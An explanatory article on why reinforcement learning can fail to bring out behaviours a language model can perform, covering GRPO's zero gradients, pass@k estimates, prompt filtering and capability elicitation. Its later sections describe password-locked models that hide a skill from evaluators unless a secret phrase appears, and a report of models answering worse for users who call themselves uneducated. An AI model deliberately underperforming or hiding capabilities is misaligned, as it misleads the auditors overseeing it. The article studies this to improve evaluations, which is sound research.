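# Exploration failure: why reinforcement learning can miss behaviours a model is able to perform

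## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what counts as a capability

Reinforcement learning scores a model's many attempts at a task and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) to make the better-scoring attempts more likely next time. Developers of large language models rely on it for mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the result. Exploration failure occurs when the model never happens to produce the behaviour that would earn a reward, so training never strengthens that behaviour, even if the model is able to perform it or could easily have learned it. This is a problem for developers who train a model further to find out what it is capable of. If a run teaches the model nothing, the task might be beyond it, or the model may simply never have made an attempt that earned a reward.

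In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on a puzzle about star-shaped graphs. Each graph has ten branches of length ten running out from a central node. The prompt lists which nodes connect to which, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to one named tip. It may reason in text first, but a program scores only the final path, giving 1 if it matches the true path and 0 otherwise. Each run lasted 24 hours on four graphics processors or 1,000 rounds of training, whichever ended first. No attempt during training matched the true path, and the success rate on fresh graphs afterwards was still zero. The same method worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model already succeeded about one time in five before training, so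 the training code was not at fault.

### From samples to an update

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one of them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a *policy*, a probability distribution over possible outputs for a given prompt, usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the weights. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training.

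*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard scoring method, in which an automatic checker returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. A reward given only for complete success is called a *sparse reward*. Under this scoring, a derivation that goes wrong only in its last line gets 0, the same as gibberish. For the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the mathematics checker looked for the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and the programming checker ran the code against test cases. The developers added a separate reward for following the required layout.

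Training tries to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_y R(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is the average score over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and over the outputs the policy gives to them. When the reward is 0 or 1, the inner sum, which is the average score on a single prompt, is simply the *success rate*, the probability that one rollout earns the reward.

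To climb this quantity the trainer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises it fastest. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the derivation, and for one prompt it takes two lines. The expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$ over all possible outputs, and only the first factor depends on the weights. The chain rule gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. In shorter notation, without $x$ and $\theta$, the gradient is therefore

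$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. The term $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, or $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ in full, is the direction in weight space that makes output $y$ more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. The exact sum covers every possible output, including correct ones that are very improbable. It is too large to compute, so trainers estimate it from a handful of rollouts. A correct answer that appears in none of those rollouts contributes nothing to the estimate.

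Raw rewards give a noisy estimate of the gradient, so in practice trainers replace the reward with the *advantage*, which is a rollout's reward minus the average reward expected for its prompt. Subtracting an average that does not depend on the particular output does not change the expected gradient, because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

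The methods differ mostly in where they get the average. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict it. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

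$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then raises the log-probability of every token in the successful rollout with weight 1.73 and lowers that of every token in the failures with weight 0.58. All tokens in a rollout share one weight, so an irrelevant step in the successful rollout is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. One success in a group of sixteen, the group size in *DeepSeek-R1*, has an advantage of 3.87. Prakash and Buvanesh used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division and would give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25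 in the four-rollout example. Under either formula, if all four rollouts had failed, each reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero, which is why the run on the ten-branch graphs made no progress.

Full GRPO adds two restraints, neither of which provides information about which answers are right. One limits how far a single batch can move a token's probability, typically to within about 20 per cent of its old value. The other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

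The updated policy then generates the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Successes therefore lead to more successes, provided the policy produces some to begin with. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by this method without any worked examples. During training, the share of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

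### Measuring rare success and variety

A single-attempt score hides the difference between a model that fails always and one that fails nearly always. For that researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a task succeeds. If the success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a success rate of 1 per cent has a pass@100 of 63 per cent. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, though, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives answers that run consistently low, as Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their remedy is to draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a correct one:

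$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With ten samples, two of them correct, and $k = 3$, the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53, where the naive formula gives 0.49. A benchmark score is the average of these estimates over many tasks.

If none of the $n$ samples is correct, the estimated success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A model that solves a task once in a thousand tries has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. A *zero-success task* is therefore one on which no sampled attempt succeeds within a stated budget, and the label applies only at that budget. A positive success rate, on the other hand, may mean very little. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so it has some chance of writing any answer at all unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues, who use pass@k, acknowledge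 that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution if $k$ were astronomically large. Producing one particular ten-token answer this way from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about $10^{50}$ tries. They therefore base their argument on values of $k$ such as 128 and 1,024.

How many different things a model tries depends on how spread out its probabilities are, and the measure of that is entropy. At one position $t$ in an answer, with $a$ running over the possible next tokens,

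$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines *policy entropy* as the average of $H_t$ over the positions in an answer, and then over answers and prompts. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 (in natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.17. A ten-token answer with nine positions like the second example and one like the first averages 0.29, so the average can be low even when the model has a real choice at one position. When entropy is low at every position, rollouts on the same prompt are nearly identical, and sixteen of them explore little more than one would.

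### Learning from someone else's answers

Developers commonly use *supervised fine-tuning* before reinforcement learning. It trains a model to imitate example answers, which teaches the model to follow instructions and lay out its replies. In discussions of reinforcement learning, the *base model* is the model before reinforcement learning starts. It may already have gone through supervised fine-tuning, as the Qwen model in the graph experiment had.

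Shao and colleagues write supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as a single formula, in which both methods move the model's weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Supervised fine-tuning takes $y$ from a collection of answers that people selected and always multiplies this gradient by 1, while GRPO has the current policy write $y$ and multiplies the gradient by a number that depends on the score. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of an online course, also explains that ordinary training uses a fixed body of data, while in policy optimization the data change with the weights.

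On a hard task, supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of an answer that the model would not have written in a million attempts, as long as somebody can supply that answer. GRPO doesn't need anyone to supply answers, but it can only reinforce what the model has already written. The source of the examples matters more here than the name of the method. Shao and colleagues also describe fine-tuning a model on its own outputs after removing the wrong ones, which is a form of imitation but depends on a first success just as GRPO does.

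### Four senses of "can do it"

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, reports an early run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 steps. Verma's diagnosis is that the model "could not do" the task "at all". Prakash and Buvanesh's model also received zero reward throughout training on the ten-branch graphs. Yet when they mixed easier graphs into the training set and changed nothing else, the same model learned to solve the hard ones. Whether it "could" do the task before that depends on what "could" means, and the word has at least four possible meanings here.

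The most demanding definition of a capability requires the model to do the task when asked. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts does not exhibit the capability to solve it, though Yue and colleagues would count the problem as within its potential. Some arguments about what reinforcement learning adds arise only from this difference in definitions.

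A model may also fail at a task under one wording of the prompt and succeed under another. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *possesses* a capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. They call this account informal, and it leaves many cases unclear, such as a prompt that contains a few worked examples or a hint at the first step.

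A capability could also include what the model would do after a little training. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately leave this out of "possesses". Their definition covers what someone could get from a model by prompting it, or what the model itself could put to misaligned use, whereas a person who holds the weights may get more by fine-tuning. There is no agreed measure of "a little", which might mean one example answer or a day of training on four processors. The graph model qualifies only if the day of training counts.

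The weakest claim is that some setting of the weights would do the task. Prakash and Buvanesh proved this for the ten-branch graphs, because training on the mixed training set reached such a setting. But the claim depends only on the network's size and design, not on what the model has learned, so it is also true of a copy of the network with random weights.

Each of these claims implies the weaker ones after it, but is not implied by them. Showing that a model lacks a capability is therefore much harder than showing that it has one. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, one good prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but however many prompts fail, there may be a better one that nobody has found. They call a capability *hidden* from a developer or auditor who does not know the prompt that brings it out. As an example of this happening by accident, they cite a 2022 finding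 by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. To study the problem in a controlled setting, they trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, so they knew the models had the capability.

When prompts fail, the obvious next step is to train the model. Prompting and training are both forms of *elicitation*, which means any effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. Training can reveal abilities that prompting misses, but not all of them. Greenblatt and colleagues list ways that fine-tuning can miss an ability the model has, including the case where reinforcement learning never comes across the good behaviour.

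## The case that failure shows little: how the training signal vanishes

If the model never produces the rewarded behaviour during a run, the run has not tested whether reinforcement would have worked. This is the main reason to read very little into a failed run. A flat reward curve is evidence about how often the starting model succeeds, but not about what that model would do after a few successes had been reinforced.

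A longer run does not necessarily help, because under the usual training methods repeated failures don't gradually move the model in the right direction.

### Why a group of failures gives no direction

If every rollout in a GRPO group gets the same reward, as when they all fail, their advantages are all zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, so trainers usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.

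Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how the update depends on the number of successes. With $k$ successes among $G$ rollouts and rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each success has an advantage of $(1 - k/G)/\sigma$ and each failure one of $-(k/G)/\sigma$. Multiplying each advantage by its rollout's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ and averaging over the group gives

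$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the successful rollouts and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the failed ones. The bracket is a direction in weight space, away from the failures and towards the successes, and $\sigma$ sets the length of the step. In a group of 16, $\sigma$ is 0.5 with eight successes, 0.24 with one and 0 with none. With no successes there is also no $\bar{s}_+$, so the group doesn't even define a direction.

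The training signal can vanish even when the failures differ a great deal from each other. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed rollouts on one problem where the model could run code. Four reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without running any code. A fifth ran out of tokens after a single failed call. The other three used all eight of their turns with the code interpreter and settled on an algorithm with a design error. A human tutor would have advised the first four and the last three quite differently, but all eight scored 0, so the GRPO gradient was zero.

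An obvious remedy is to penalise failure, with a reward of −1 instead of 0. Under GRPO this changes nothing, because subtracting the mean removes any constant. The plain policy gradient subtracts no mean, so there each failed rollout does move the weights. But if every output earns the same reward $c$, the movements cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = c \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

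The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so no change to the weights can lower them all at once. In a real batch, the updates from failures don't cancel exactly. The update makes the sampled failures less likely, and most of the probability they lose goes to other failures, because nearly everything the model writes on such a task is a failure. The weights drift in a direction that depends on which failures were sampled.

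The average is zero only if success is impossible. If success has a small probability $p$, penalising failure still pulls the model towards success on average, but the pull is proportional to $p$, while the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. If successful and failed rollouts have gradients of similar size, a success rate of one in ten million would require roughly $10^{14}$ rollouts before the pull stood out from the noise, whereas a success would typically occur by chance after about $10^7$. Bay and Yearick mention a method that scores each rollout against a fixed reference instead of the group mean. An all-failure group then produces an update, but that update has the same weakness.

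With PPO, the second network's prediction replaces the group mean. If the network initially predicts 0.1, every failure has an advantage of about −0.1, which acts as a small penalty. As failures accumulate, the prediction falls towards 0 and the penalty shrinks with it. The network makes a new prediction at every token. If it has been trained on successes from other tasks, its prediction may rise after a good step, and PPO as usually configured can then give that step a positive advantage even in a rollout that fails. But if no rollout has ever succeeded on a task, that task's rewards can't train the network to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

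The penalty for drifting from the reference copy has its own gradient, which does not depend on reward. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out this penalty and the limit on update size when it derives the zero gradient for all-failure groups. With the penalty included, the weights can still move, but only back towards the starting model, which was already failing. Other prompts in the same batch are a more promising source of change because all prompts share one set of weights, though their updates can help or harm the failing task, depending on the tasks involved.

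### The odds of a first success

Learning from the task itself therefore has to wait for a success. For a success rate of $p$, the chance that a group contains at least one is simply pass@$k$ with $k = G$:

$$1 - (1-p)^G.$$

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, use this formula to describe what they call the reachability of correct answers. For a group of 16, the chance of at least one success is 56 per cent when the success rate is 5 per cent, 15 per cent when it is 1 per cent, and 1.6 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent. It takes roughly $0.7/p$ rollouts to have an even chance of seeing a success, or 700 for a task that the model solves once in a thousand tries. Larger groups raise the chance of a success on each prompt, but if the total number of rollouts is fixed, they also mean fewer groups, and the expected number of successes over the run stays at $p$ times the total.

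That total can be very large and still not be enough, particularly when a task has many steps. A training run with 48 prompts per round, 16 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 rounds produces 768,000 rollouts. Suppose each task has ten steps, and a rollout earns the reward only if all ten succeed. Suppose also that every step has the same chance of success, independently of the others, and that this chance stays constant until the first reward arrives.

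| Chance of success per step | Chance of completing all ten | Expected successes in 768,000 rollouts | Chance of no success at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 0.00000095 | 0.73 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 0.0000059 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 0.40 | 0.0001 | 80 | practically zero |

Doubling the chance per step from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the chance of completing the task by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The stronger model is only twice as reliable at each step, but a developer comparing the two runs might conclude that the models differ in kind, because one would learn nothing while the other would collect 80 successes even before any reinforcement took effect. The weaker model would get the first five steps right in about 246 rollouts, all of which would score 0. It would need a run about 13 times as long to expect a single success.

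At 0.25 per step, two runs with the same model, prompts and settings could easily differ by luck, with one success in one run and none in the other. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, found this kind of variation in real training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, five times on 1,023 mathematics problems, changing only the random seed. They then focused on 292 hard problems, which the model solved in at most about 10 per cent of 128 attempts. Of these, 218 earned no reward in at least one run, but only 64 earned none in all five, so the other 154 were rewarded in some runs and not in others. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once. A developer with only one of those runs would often have been wrong to conclude from a missing reward that the model could not solve the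 problem.

### How a first success can be lost

A single success may not lead to a second. Suppose the model with a 0.2 chance per step succeeds early in the run, and the update raises the chance of every step by 20 per cent, to 0.24, on all the prompts. That is about the largest increase the usual limit allows in one batch. The model is now six times as likely to complete the task, but another 768,000 rollouts would still produce only 0.49 successes on average. For the model at 0.4, the same improvement raises each step to 0.48, and it now succeeds once every two rounds instead of once every 12. Each success brings another improvement, so this model learns faster and faster while the first one stalls.

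Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that when they trained on one hard problem alone, the reward often stayed at zero until one lucky success, and the model then learned quickly. In an ordinary run, many other updates come between successes and can undo what the first one gained. Making one answer more likely takes probability away from others, including correct answers that were not sampled in the group.

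Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group has this effect. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a rollout is correct in any way, and $\tau$ the chance that it is correct in one particular, rare way. A group of $N$ rollouts produces an update but contains no example of the rare solution with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu - \tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the chance of missing the rare solution, and the other two subtract the cases in which all rollouts score the same. If the model is right half the time but uses the rare method in only 1 per cent of attempts, a group of eight will miss the rare method but still produce an update 92 per cent of the time. Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a policy that chose among 128,000 answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate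 sizes it became concentrated on fewer correct answers while the rest became less likely. Very small groups did less damage because they seldom produced an update, and very large ones did less because they sampled the rare answers. The simulation is much simpler than a language model, so its group sizes don't apply to one, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

Repeated successes aren't always enough for a model to learn either, which counts against blaming every flat curve on exploration. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models on mathematics and followed the problems that each model initially solved less than 10 per cent of the time. Depending on the model, between 17 and 30 per cent of these hard problems earned rewards during training but still had a success rate below 10 per cent at the end. To test whether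 successes were too scarce, the researchers sampled more rollouts and reused earlier successes, so that each group of eight rollouts contained exactly one correct answer. These problems still lagged behind the other hard ones. Chakma and colleagues later repeated the training with the smallest of the three models and found that such problems did improve, at about a third of the rate of the hard problems that the first study had classed as learnable. Slow learning after a success therefore appears to be real, but "unlearnable" overstates it, and its cause is still unsettled.

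### How common all-failure prompts are

Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about 4 billion weights, 32 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a public set of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. The model produced at least one correct rollout for fewer than half of the problems, so at that budget more than half of the training set gave it no success to learn from.

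Other measurements vary widely. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) used a version of the same set with about 14,000 problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights failed all 32 attempts on 46.6 per cent of them, and a newer one with 8 billion did so on 25.8 per cent. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports a figure of about 7 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion weights, which made 64 attempts at each of 2,000 problems sampled from another collection. In Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, a Llama model with 8 billion weights failed all 64 attempts on 4 per cent. The share of unsolved problems depends on the problems, the model, the number of attempts and the limit on answer length. Qu and colleagues point out that a tight limit cuts off long answers, which makes problems look harder than they are.

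Training usually samples fewer than 32 answers per prompt, so wasted groups are more common than these figures suggest. Bay and Yearick calculate that with groups of eight, 44 per cent of the groups on Big-Math would produce no GRPO update because the answers are all right or all wrong. With groups of 64, 17 per cent still would. They describe 11.2 per cent as producing no update at any group size, but they treat problems with no success in 64 attempts as having a success rate of exactly zero, and some of those would probably be solved with a few hundred more attempts.

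### Recipes that discard the failures

Many developers discard groups with identical rewards because such groups use computing time but provide no training signal. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language models, calls this "zero gradient signal filtering". The trainer removes these groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch. *PyVision-RL* (2026) applies the same rule to models that work with images. *ReNCE* (2026) points out that a prompt the trainer rejects in one round can come back later, when the policy may have become good enough to solve it occasionally.

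Filtering before training starts is harsher, because the prompt never comes back. Several technical reports from 2026 describe it:

- For *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the rewards differed. This removed 74 per cent of the mathematical reasoning samples and saved an estimated 1,239 hours of processor time on those alone.
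- *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which covers training for olympiad mathematics, kept only the proof problems that the starting model solved in one, two or three of four attempts.
- *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) used five attempts for mathematics and two for programming. Removing the problems with success rates of 0 and 1 brought a measurable gain.

These budgets allow very few attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, it will fail all four of four attempts 66 per cent of the time, and both of two attempts 81 per cent of the time. The filters therefore remove many problems that the model sometimes solves. That may well be a sensible use of computing time, but it limits what we can infer from the finished model. If the model still can't solve the hardest problems in the original collection, one reason may be that it never trained on them.

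Some of the problems are rightly discarded. *LongZero* (2026), in which a model writes its own questions about long texts and trains on them, reports that the questions the model always got wrong were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same thing. No amount of exploration would make such a question useful for training.

A filter can also end a run. In *AgriManager* (2026), a benchmark for farm management decisions, the trainer sampled four rollouts per prompt and discarded prompts whose rewards were all equal. One version of the model, which had to name its action without reasoning first, drifted towards taking no action. Once all four rollouts did nothing, their rewards matched, leaving no difference from which the model could learn to act again. The run stopped at step 16, after the filter had removed all 16 prompts in five consecutive rounds.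 The benchmark scores a stopped run at its last checkpoint, so a poor result from this run reflects the loss of variety in its rollouts more than how well the model could learn to manage a farm.

### What a flat curve cannot distinguish

None of this is evidence that a failing model has the capability. Suppose that in the ten-step example one of the steps is completely beyond the model. The reward then stays at 0 for all 1,000 rounds. A model with a 0.2 chance at every step produces the same curve 92 per cent of the time. Seeing that curve should therefore raise the odds that the model is the incapable one rather than the capable one by a factor of only about 1.08.

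The same curve is strong evidence against a more capable starting model. If the model had a 0.4 chance of success at each of the ten steps, the probability of 768,000 failures in a row would be about $10^{-35}$. Any overall success rate above about four in a million would have produced at least one success at least 95 per cent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that a single group with no successes indicates a low success probability. So the failed run shows that the starting model succeeds very rarely, if at all, under the prompts, length limit and checker that the developer used. Below four in a million, the run's results hardly help distinguish a model that needs one lucky attempt from a model that would never have one. Thirty attempts at each step separately would usually be enough to distinguish them,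 but the run scored only complete rollouts.

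## Systems that failed under reinforcement learning and were then shown to be capable

A failed run is misleading only if the model had the capability all along, and evidence for that has to come from outside the run. Greenblatt and colleagues got such evidence from *password-locked models*, which perform well only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The researchers could measure a model's capability by including the phrase, and then see how much of that performance training would recover for someone who did not know the phrase.

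### Hiding a skill behind a password

Each experiment started with a strong model and a weak one. For programming, the strong model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights that the researchers had trained further on GPT-4's solutions. The weak model was usually Pythia-1B, an older model with a billion weights. Pythia-1B often made no real attempt at the tasks, so the researchers first trained it to imitate the strong model. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the DeepSeek model to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and the weak model's answers when it did not. The password was an innocuous sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at the beginning and end of the prompt. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained some other irrelevant phrase, so that only the real password would bring out good answers.

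The main experiments covered four tasks:

- Code generation used 3,837 programming problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve. A program had to produce the right output on test cases.
- MATH is a set of 12,500 mathematics problems that call for written reasoning.
- For code critiques, the model had to explain the mistake in each of 3,726 faulty programs. A critique counted as valid if a separate model rated its meaning as close enough to a reference explanation.
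- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, of which the researchers used 15,439. Here the locked model learned the correct answers directly instead of a strong model's answers.

Prompts raised the locked models' accuracy only when they contained something very close to the actual password. Worked examples and simple tricks for getting round a model's restrictions did not help. An auditor who relied on prompting alone would have rated these models about as capable as the weak ones they imitated.

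### Training with rewards alone

In the reward-only tests, the researchers assumed that the trainer could recognise a correct answer but had no good answers to show the model. They used a sparse reward and two methods that, like GRPO, repeatedly sample from the updated model.

The simpler one is *expert iteration*. In each round, the locked model writes one answer to each of 640 problems. The trainer keeps the best 64, choosing at random between equal scores, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. The updated model then answers the next 640 problems, and this continues for 50 rounds, or 32,000 answers in total. If the model starts with a success rate of 1 per cent, the first round yields about six correct answers. These make up about a tenth of the 64 it trains on, compared with a hundredth of its own output. If its success rate then rose to 10 per cent, nearly all of the next 64 would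 be correct. But if no answer is correct, the trainer picks 64 failures at random, and the model learns to imitate its own mistakes.

The other method, *iterated DPO*, learns from pairs. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ to the same prompt and minimises

$$L = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

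where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model and $\beta$ a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. In each of 12 rounds, the model wrote two answers to each of about 1,100 problems, and the trainer used only the pairs whose scores differed. The frozen copy was the model as it stood at the start of the round. A pair of failures is therefore as useless as a GRPO group without a success. At a success rate of 1 per cent, about 22 of the 1,100 pairs in a round would be usable. At 0.01 per cent, four rounds in five would have none.

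Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. Greenblatt and colleagues observed that expert iteration reinforced a few answers that were correct by luck, then built on them until the model performed nearly as well as it did with the password. Results on MATH were worse when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at these problems that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

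The researchers also varied the weak model while keeping the same strong answers behind the password. Besides Pythia models of different sizes, they tried a fixed random distribution over tokens, which produces gibberish whatever the prompt. Neither method recovered the skill from that starting point, although in one additional experiment a single run rose above chance after the first round of DPO. The researchers found this very surprising and suspected a side effect of the locking. The hidden skill was the same in each case, so the quality of the starting answers most likely explains why training succeeded with some weak models and failed with others.

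The choice of algorithm mattered too. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried PPO but had difficulty getting it to work. A developer who tried only PPO might have attributed the failure to the model.

### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on good answers unlocked the same models with very little data. For the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. A model can hardly learn to program from one solved problem, so the improvement must have come mostly from knowledge it already had.

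Training on a few demonstrations worked even on the models that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained to output random tokens, which needed only slightly more demonstrations than the others. These models are the study's clearest evidence that a run can fail because of exploration rather than capacity. Reinforcement learning did not improve them, but they gave good answers as soon as they were given the password, and a few demonstrations were enough for them to do so without it.

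Demonstrations were less effective on MMLU, where a few hundred were needed to recover most of the performance. The researchers suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorise. One letter out of four carries at most two bits, whereas a solved problem shows the model a whole style of answering.

On critiques, fine-tuning quickly improved the password-locked model, but its performance levelled off well below what it achieved with the password. This is probably because the strong model for this task was trained with reinforcement learning, which worked better here than fine-tuning on the reference critiques. Using the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations nearly closed the gap. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level, but often left them far below their performance with the password.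 Someone who tests a model by fine-tuning it on poor examples may therefore underestimate it, and good examples may not exist for a skill beyond human experts.

Training on good demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or of one difficulty, unlocked the others just as well. When the researchers locked programming and mathematics in a single model, demonstrations of either helped with both. They also tried fine-tuning on a few answers of middling quality before starting reinforcement learning. This often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone, though it worked best when they stopped the fine-tuning early.

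### How far the password result carries

Roger and Greenblatt, in *Stress-testing capability elicitation by training*, conclude that reinforcement learning fails only if the starting model is really bad. That is reassuring for tasks where a model already succeeds now and then, but less so for a task with no successes in thousands of attempts, where the starting model may well be bad enough for reinforcement learning to fail. If the success rate is one in 100,000 and stays there, expert iteration has a 73 per cent chance of finding no correct answer in its 32,000 attempts.

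Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models may be easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden ability, for several reasons. They had trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce, whereas a real model might produce none. The locked models had also seen many examples of the strong behaviour during training, so even without the password it may have been easier to elicit than an ability that a model has picked up incidentally. And the lock is a simple rule about one phrase, while a natural failure could depend on the context in much more complicated ways.

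The locks were somewhat fragile. On some tasks, even fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's poor answers raised accuracy slightly. To check whether locks added by fine-tuning are unusually easy to remove, the researchers trained tiny models with 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the password rule from the start of training, while others learned the task first and the rule afterwards. Those that learned the rule from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but they did unlock.

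Roger's earlier experiment in *Password-locked models* had a more pessimistic result. Four small Pythia models learned to add one-digit numbers by writing out the steps. Without the password, they answered short sums correctly, but in sums of seven to ten numbers they left out every number after the sixth. Roger fine-tuned them on correct short sums and then applied reinforcement learning to sums of all lengths. Without the password, accuracy on the long sums barely rose in any of the four models. After the training, the two smaller models still answered much better with the password, so they had kept the skill but the training had not taught them to use it without the password. The two larger models lost some of the skill. Roger thinks longer training or more expertise might have solved this particular task, and the later study suggests that reinforcement learning generally does better than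 it did here.

Roger's other task was writing product reviews that would score as many stars as possible. Reinforcement learning quickly produced generic praise such as "excellent product". It worked just as well on a model trained only on reviews with three stars or fewer, so this success shows how easy the task was rather than how well training can uncover a hidden skill.

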